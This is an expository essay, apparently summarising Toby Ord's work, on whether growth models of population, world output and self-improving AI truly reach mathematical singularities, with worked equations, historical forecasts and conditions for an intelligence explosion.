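Even when a quantity does go to infinity, the cause may be the way it is measured. The infinity at the Schwarzschild radius came from the choice of coordinates, and Ord argues that some measures of AI could produce an infinity in the same way. His example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake.

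Suppose an AI system does a series of one-hour tasks and has the same chance p of succeeding at each. On average, it fails once in every 1/(1 − p) tasks.

| Success rate per task | Mean time between failures | Length of an unbroken run it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 hours | about 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours | about 693 hours |
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours | about 6,931 hours |
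| 100% | no value | no limit |

At 100% the formula divides by zero. If the success rate starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month, the mean time between failures is 10 hours at first and 100 hours after nine months, and it becomes infinite in the tenth. It follows a hyperbola exactly. But all that happens in the tenth month is that the system stops making mistakes. (If each tenfold cut in failures takes equally long, as engineers might more realistically hope, the mean time grows exponentially and there is no singularity at all.)

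Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It behaves much like the last column of the table if we think of a long task as a series of short ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of routine computer work in METR's test. A system with that reliability might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. METR could not record an infinite horizon, since its tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work.

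Ord makes a similar point about computing power. Even with an unlimited supply, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at work whose quality no program can score. The system's abilities at such work could level off while computing power went to infinity.

Some changes of scale leave an infinity in place. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every five years improves linearly on this scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord observes that people can therefore disagree about whether progress is exponential even when they agree on every result. They cannot disagree in this way about a blow-up, because the rating is a logarithm of the odds, so if one becomes infinite on some date, the other does too. The infinity would disappear if progress were measured by the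 program's percentage of wins, which would only reach 100.

One can always find a measure that stays finite. In Moravec's equations, computer speed V becomes infinite at t = 1, but the time needed for one calculation, 1/V, falls to zero. Physicists settle such cases with a measure of curvature that is the same in all coordinates, and nobody has an equivalent for intelligence. We can still ask whether the end state is possible. A system could answer every question on a test correctly, but no computer can finish a calculation in zero time, so Moravec's equations must fail before t = 1 whichever measure he uses.

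## Does the long record of population and output point to a singularity?

Unlike intelligence, population has a natural unit, and estimates of it go back thousands of years. In a November 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population estimates. They calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

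They started from an idea about cooperation. Animals compete for food and space, so their growth usually slows as numbers rise. People can communicate, and the three authors suggested that a population in close enough contact acts like a single player in a game against nature. Growth might then speed up as numbers rise. They assumed that the percentage growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and looked for the k that best fitted 24 historical estimates. It came out at 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to N, as in the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = x². With their constants, the solution is

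N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, though the authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years. The table compares the formula with population estimates, which up to 1990 are those that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
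| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms noted that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It was still above because it grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only about 1.5%. But its growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). By 2020 the formula required 14%, and actual growth was about 1%. On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

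The authors hardly expected an infinite number of people. Kremer describes the date, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as "presumably in jest". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless introduced him as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". The paper's serious purpose was to argue for population control. Pessimists at the time predicted famine, but the authors replied that technology had always kept up with population growth, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted to hold the population constant by reducing the average family to just above two children. Birth rates did fall, and in most countries this happened without the heavy taxes on large families that some people were proposing.

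The authors were very confident in the curve. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also wrote that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point, but the turning point lay within that 4%.

### Kremer's explanation

The American economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why growth might be proportional to population. His model has four steps:

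1. The amount of land is fixed. If twice as many people work it with the same technology, they produce less than twice as much, so income per person falls.
2. Population grows when income is above a certain subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Each level of technology therefore supports a particular number of people.
3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
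4. Population follows technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to the number of people.

Suppose A is the level of technology and p is the population. Output is A × p^α, where α is less than 1, so income per person is A/p^(1−α). If income stays at subsistence, the growth rate of p must equal the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, was one-third. With that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Since the growth rate of A is g × p, where g measures each person's inventiveness, the growth rate of p is g × p/(1 − α), which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

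Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. Across the 37 periods in his data, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. If that relationship had continued from 1960 onwards, population would have become infinite in about 2023.

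Kremer's full model also allows the acceleration to end. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves fast enough, income rises above subsistence. At higher incomes parents have fewer children, and population growth slows. Kremer assumed this fall in births rather than deriving it from the model, because modern evidence and several economic theories suggested it.

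#### Regions cut off by the sea

Population and technology rose together, but that alone doesn't show that more people caused faster progress. Kremer tested the causal claim with a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world and almost ended contact between them. If more people cause faster progress, and the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest region should have progressed fastest. Kremer compared the regions in about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas.

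| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without those tools |

Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. The people of Flinders Island, which is smaller than Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Counting the island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

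That is still very few cases, and size may matter for other reasons, since larger landmasses also tend to have more domesticable plants and animals. The model predicts ranks better than quantities. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. It also required a link between population and growth more than six times as strong as the one he had measured in the world data. He suggested several possible explanations, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC. The experiment is decent evidence that more people meant faster progress, but not that growth was exactly proportional to population, and the date of any blow-up depends on the exact relationship.

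### Later forecasts

Later researchers mostly studied world output instead of population. Until about 1800 the two moved almost together, because most people lived close to subsistence. Since then output has grown much faster than population. The table compares Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) and Roodman's 2020 model.

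| Forecast by | Data | Type of curve | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | World output since 2 million BC | Several exponentials, each taking over from the last | A new mode within a century, with output doubling in weeks |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output since the year 0, and share prices | A power law with waves | A singularity in 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | Growth that tends to rise with output, plus chance | An explosion in 2047 (median), give or take 16 years |

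Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials missed the data by only 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and became infinite in 2004. The sum had an advantage in fitting the data, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double about every six years under industry. Farming and industry each sped up growth more than a hundredfold, so Hanson supposed that the next mode of growth might too.

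Hanson's forecast was very sensitive to how he combined the modes. In June 1998, in an email called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. By May 2000 he preferred a formula that allowed gradual transitions, and his forecast fell to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The new formula reduced the average error only from 1.8% to 1.7%, so he had almost no basis in the historical data for preferring one forecast to the other.

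Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population with a power law plus waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches. The power law alone put the singularity in 2078. With waves, the best fit gave 2056 and another gave 2079, and they arrived at 2052 after repeating the exercise with some of the data left out. They expected an abrupt change of regime rather than an infinite quantity, and took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the change had begun. The theory is hard to refute because it is compatible with both further acceleration and a slowdown. Their forecast that the Dow Jones share index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026 was easier to check. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it was far below 100,000 in 2026.

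David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, simulated thousands of alternative histories with a model that allowed for random events such as plagues and wars. In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median explosion came in 1527. In those starting from actual output in 2019, it came in 2047, and the probability that no explosion would ever happen was 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the model's structure is right, which Roodman's own tests gave reason to doubt. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations from earlier data, while the four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

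Roodman concluded that the human economy is unstable and could as easily collapse as take off, and he did not expect infinite output. In one simulation that included natural resources, the boom used them up and output fell. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), he still gave a median year of 2047, but contrasted it with a reasonable case that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up.

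### How much of the record is guesswork

Most of these studies rely on the same few sources for the distant past. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their defence of their early estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how the main datasets depend on one another. Angus Maddison's estimates before 1500 draw heavily on the atlas, and Brad De Long's combine Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes. Hanson used De Long's series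 and passed it on to Johansen and Sornette. Because the datasets share sources, the closeness of 2047 and 2052 is weak evidence for either date.

Independent estimates of past world population differ greatly. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones gave 7 million people and the ecologist Edward Deevey gave 86.5 million. For about the year 1, the four datasets that Kremer compared range from 133 million to 300 million. Johansen and Sornette also noted that population figures for past centuries rely on statistical models, which could make the record smoother than the actual growth was.

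Kremer replied, reasonably, that growth rose with population in all four datasets and that random errors would tend to hide the relationship, not create it. The acceleration itself is beyond serious doubt. If the population had grown by just 0.1% a year from 4 million in 10,000 BC, there would now be more than 600 billion people, so average growth must have been far slower than it was in the twentieth century. Bad data leave much more doubt about the shape of the acceleration, and that shape determines whether the curve has a singularity.

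### One curve or a few spurts

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel was not convinced by the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. He thought Hanson's series of exponentials was the neatest alternative, but found it more likely that growth within each era was irregular and had some upper limit. An era of faster growth might begin when a breakthrough raised that limit.

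Farming shows how a spurt could happen. Suppose total food is what people find plus what they grow, and the part they grow increases at a faster rate. That part makes little difference to the total while it is small, but once it is large, the total grows at nearly the same rate as that part. Overall growth then jumps to a new rate, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that a singularity follows if the growth rate rises with any positive power of output, even if it is not proportional to output. He estimated the power at about 0.55, so an economy ten times larger would grow about three and a half times as fast. He also objected that critics rarely specify a statistical model that the data could refute.

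But he conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, that quite possibly all of them are behind us, and that the data are so bad that his mathematics might be no more informative than a verbal debate. He added that a series of spurts could still lead to a singularity if each came after a shorter wait and was much faster than the one before. That is true, but there have been only two or three such spurts, too few to establish a trend in their timing.

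### The broken link, and how AI might restore it

The fall in birth rates is the strongest evidence against extending the old curve. In Kremer's model, extra output supports more people, who have more ideas. For about the past century, people in most of the world have used extra output to live better and have had fewer children. Ideas still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people to have ideas.

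This can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he explains that if new ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers must keep growing just to keep the growth rate constant. Without the feedback from output to population, these models give no reason to expect growth to speed up.

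Machines might supply the missing researchers. A company can spend its income on computers, use them to run AI systems that do research, and earn more from the results. Ord describes a further feedback in which better software lets the same computers do more research, so ideas enlarge the workforce directly. Davidson finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour very effectively, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write that hyperbolic growth is back "as a hypothesis about software".

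The historical record gives this argument some support, because growth seems to have accelerated when extra output led to more people, and so more minds. The record cannot show how well AI systems will replace human researchers, or how quickly ideas will get harder to find. The old dates also don't apply to AI, because the curves behind them reflect a world in which a new researcher took about twenty years to raise, whereas a company with enough computers can copy an AI system in minutes.

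## Under what conditions would self-improving AI reach a mathematical singularity?

The simplest model of self-improving AI reaches a singularity in four years. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4. Ord uses these figures to explain a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

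Solomonoff's own version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), also includes money. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and that progress speeds up in proportion to the size of the research community, counting both people and machines. Let c be the size of that community (1 at the start), x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

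dc/dt = R × x

and the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. Cheaper computing buys more researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Combining the two equations gives one in which c grows roughly in proportion to c² once it is large, so it blows up for any positive R. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, the blow-up comes after a little over four and a half years. A tenth of that spending delays it to about 11 years, and a hundredth to a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

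Solomonoff thought that about forty years after he wrote, the hardware for 10,000 artificial researchers would cost $100 million, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 more years. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, so he didn't expect an actual infinity. He predicted that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

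The model requires computing to improve exponentially with research effort, but Moravec found that a much weaker relationship can also produce a singularity. He judged his first equations too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computers produce all the knowledge, the time they need to produce the next unit is 1 divided by their total computing power.

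- If computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, successive units take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These times add up to about 1.64, so there is a singularity.
- If it is only proportional to knowledge, they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This sum passes every limit, though very slowly (the first million units take about 14.4), and knowledge grows exponentially.

Moravec used the square of knowledge because each computer's speed and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. The border between the two cases surprised him, and he returned to it in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003). There he found that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, a possibility that many later models left out.

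### Jones's equation with machines as the researchers

Recent models add the problem that ideas get harder to find. They start from an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work.

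The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers, L, is fixed, this rate halves each time technology doubles. With L fixed, any positive β makes growth slower than exponential, which is why Jones needed a growing population to explain steady growth.

To apply the equation to self-improving AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a unit of computing power can do. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the amount of computing power, C, is fixed. Research labour is then C × A, and substituting this for L gives

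dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant, so apart from a constant factor this is the equation dx/dt = x^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency makes the workforce's output 2^λ times as large and further progress 2^β times as hard. If λ is greater than β, output increases by more than the difficulty does, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, A keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate.

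Economists usually express the condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ = β, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

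*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule that also covers research by people and machines together. To apply it, list every route by which a 1% rise in efficiency affects the speed of further progress, multiply the strengths of the links along each route, and add the results. If the total effect is more than 1%, progress accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. In Jones's equation with machine researchers, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through research labour contributes λ, so the total is again 1 + λ − β.

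Fully automating AI research therefore does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines improve. The total might also exceed 1 for a while and then fall as human labour, computing power or data becomes scarce, which would produce a spurt of growth.

### A date worked out from the equation

Li and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, central values from a 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. That makes the exponent 1.39 and r about 1.386. At the start, efficiency grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant, or about 15.4% a month with continuous compounding. The blow-up date follows from two numbers:

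1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = about 16.65 months

The rate does not stay constant, so the first doubling takes 3.94 months instead of 4.5, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. (If the first doubling really took 4.5 months, the date would move to 19 months.)

| Efficiency compared with the start | Month in which the model reaches it |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 13.9 |
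| 1,000 times | 15.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 16.6 |
| Infinite | 16.65 |

Li and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration of their mathematics, not as a forecast of AI development. The example depends heavily on λ, which Ord limits to at most 1 in Jones's model. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. With λ at 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Solomonoff gave a possible reason for such a large effect in an afterthought to his article: the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas human scientists can only talk to one another.

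Two sets of values can also have the same r but different blow-up dates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, r is still about 1.39, but the blow-up comes after about 23 months. The ratio r determines whether the model has a singularity, and the date depends on the difference between λ and β and the starting growth rate.

Progress does not have to follow a power law exactly for blow-up to occur. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove that if progress at every level of ability is at least as fast as some power law with an exponent above 1, blow-up comes no later than it would under that power law. This is a strong assumption because it covers levels of ability that nobody has observed.

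Diverting part of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, would usually only postpone the singularity. In the example, permanently diverting half of it delays the singularity from about 17 months to about 44. To remove the singularity, the diverted share has to rise with capability, from 47% at ten times the starting efficiency to 85% at a thousand times, and efficiency then grows exponentially. Li and colleagues add that this still doesn't ensure that safety research keeps up, because its returns might be worse.

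#### Why the date would be uncertain

Real discoveries arrive irregularly, so Li and colleagues model them as random events. Each discovery multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as efficiency rises. The blow-up is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date is now random. The spread of possible dates depends on how large the discoveries are.

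| Each discovery multiplies efficiency by | Average date (months) | Range containing 90% of dates (months) | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Randomness in the timing of discoveries averages out over many small improvements, so the date of a blow-up is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large ones. The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the blow-up approaches. If each discovery doubles efficiency, the standard deviation of the time remaining is 37% of its average, whether that average is 20 months or two weeks.

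Uncertainty about r matters even more. With the same β and starting growth rate as in the example, the blow-up is more than five years away if r is 1.1 and about 54 years away if r is 1.01. Li and colleagues used a probability distribution for r that gave a 74% chance of a value above 1. In the cases where r was above 1, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 7% of the waits were longer than ten years. All of these cases end in a blow-up, but the average wait was infinite because values of r just above 1 produce enormous waits.

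### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The power law is only an assumption. Ord gives a counter-example from pure mathematics, written here as dA/dt = A log A. It meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at every level of A, yet A never becomes infinite in finite time. A 1% rise in A always speeds up progress by more than 1%, but the excess shrinks towards zero as A grows.

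Kurzweil, who doubted that knowledge could become infinite, favoured this form. In the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he attributed the logarithm to a network effect. Ord describes how this might work. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A.

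This happens only under a narrow range of conditions. If ideas also get harder to find, growth can easily become slower than exponential. Ord says the possibility would be little more than a minor point of interest if AI improved continuously, as these equations assume.

### Progress in rounds

AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. Developers have to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound from the loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

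Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. If A instead grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year. With rounds of fixed length, A is finite on every date, however steeply the gains increase, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

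For a singularity, the rounds must get shorter. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions both hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains in A to add up to infinity. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite amount, A can never rise by more than that, even after infinitely many rounds. Together, the two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the rounds take two years in total. Because the total gain has no limit, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and those rounds finish before the two years are up.

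Ord uses two extreme examples to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in about 2.1 units of time. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit as the rounds continue, so there is no singularity.

In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, very slightly less than in the first, and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 units of time, and the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at that date. One unit of time earlier, however, A has gained only about 461. Until the very end, A grows far less than in the first example, which has no singularity.

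Solomonoff's model passes Ord's test because each round takes half as long as the one before. But many apparent signs of an approaching singularity are compatible with rounds of fixed length. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time shrinks towards zero although every round takes a year. Ord also considers growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would keep growing but never become infinite in a finite time. No finite run of measurements can show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on how the process continues at every higher level.

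#### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues obtain a similar result by adding a delay to Jones's equation. In their model, the difficulty of new ideas depends on the latest software, but the research workforce runs on software from some months earlier, because new systems take time to deploy. If the delay is three months, research labour during any three-month period depends on levels of A from before that period began. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite at the end of the period. The same reasoning applies to every later period, so no value of r can produce a singularity.

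Growth can still be very fast. With r at about 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A, and so the number of digits in A, eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof covers only models in which all AI research labour is subject to the delay. If some improvements sped up research immediately, they would add a second feedback loop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the delay between generations might shrink a good deal, since better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each new system could train its successor faster, progress might keep accelerating. Ord accepts that a long enough series of such gains would meet his first condition, but he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software tools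 around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out unless the underlying model improved as well. Developing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

This objection affects the worked example early on, not only as efficiency approaches infinity. The first doubling takes about four months, and by the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the next doubling takes about eight days. The continuous equation is a poor approximation almost from the start if training and deploying a new system takes months, but it could be accurate for most of the rise in efficiency if they take hours.

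#### The phases Ord expects

Ord finds it plausible that each round multiplies A by roughly the same factor and that generation time falls until it meets some minimum. Growth would then pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
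3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The difference between the first phase and the third could be huge. Suppose each round improves AI by 20%. With two rounds a year, AI becomes 1.44 times as capable each year, while with a round every week, it becomes about 13,000 times as capable each year.

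The ceiling could come from today's type of chip or neural network, which may have a best possible version, or from the training data, which may lack information that some skills require. Physics also sets limits. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits a second. Jafari and colleagues use limits of this kind to work out when a blow-up is impossible. Ord stresses that an explosion might stop well short of the most intelligent system physics allows, so we should not assume the resulting system would be close to all-knowing.

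### Efficiency and capability

Ord points out that the standard model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence. As A rises, the same computers do more of the same kind of research work, as if the company had hired more researchers. That is enough only if more research work can substitute for better research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single workforce with a long list of research tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all.

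AI progress then has two parts. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient. The tasks complement one another, so abundant work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the tasks substitute for each other, and in this model it lies between 0 and 1.

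If computing power were unlimited, AI could do its share of the tasks in any quantity and people could concentrate on the rest, but the tasks left to people would still limit total research. Tadepalli calculates that research could reach at most (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people produce alone, where s is the share of tasks that only people can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research output if σ = 0 | Maximum research output if σ = 0.61 |
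|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

Efficiency gains alone therefore reach a limit that rises only when AI learns to do new tasks. Capability gains alone cannot produce a singularity either, because they spread a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks without adding any work. Total research can then never exceed what the people and machines supply together.

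An explosion requires both parts to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas. Suppose that as the general level of AI technology, A, rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). Tadepalli shows that growth explodes only if

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The first inequality is the standard condition, and with η = 1 it becomes λ > β. The second is new, and it is easier to satisfy when σ is close to 1, because the remaining human tasks are then less of a bottleneck. Satisfying one inequality by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If both hold, A reaches infinity in finite time.

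In this model, people always keep some AI research tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. The standard derivation instead starts by assuming that machines do all the tasks. Under this model, observers can measure the human share while AI research is still only partly automated.

The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but omits what they need for experiments and for training new systems, either of which might become the bottleneck. Its equations are also continuous, so Ord's objection about rounds applies to its singularity as much as to the simpler model's. The two inequalities are better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about whether anything would become infinite.

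### Acceleration without infinity

Progress can still accelerate without reaching a singularity. In the worked example, efficiency is already a hundred times its starting level almost three months before the blow-up date. If progress followed that curve until efficiency had risen a thousandfold and then stopped, there would be no singularity, but the gain would still have come in about fifteen and a half months.

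Growth can also be dangerously fast without being super-exponential. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then has no further effect on its pace. The growth curve keeps its shape, but a decade of progress at the human rate takes one year. Society has a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals has a much larger lead in ability. Because generation time matters so much in his analysis, Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for training new models.

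In 1985, Solomonoff was also concerned with a finite number. He considered a scientific community a hundred times as large as the one he knew, and asked readers to imagine the advances of the previous hundred years all arriving in a single year. These included relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand.

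## Is an intelligence explosion likely, and has one begun?

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave I. J. Good's argument a more careful form. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he set it out in three premises:

1. Before long, people will create AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
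3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's premises imply that AI++ will exist before too long. He meant "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades, so his argument does not require a sudden event. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

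The second premise depends on how people create AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method to produce something far more intelligent. Chalmers expected engineers to reach AI by a method they could extend. Current systems support his expectation so far, since companies have improved them for years by training larger models on more data.

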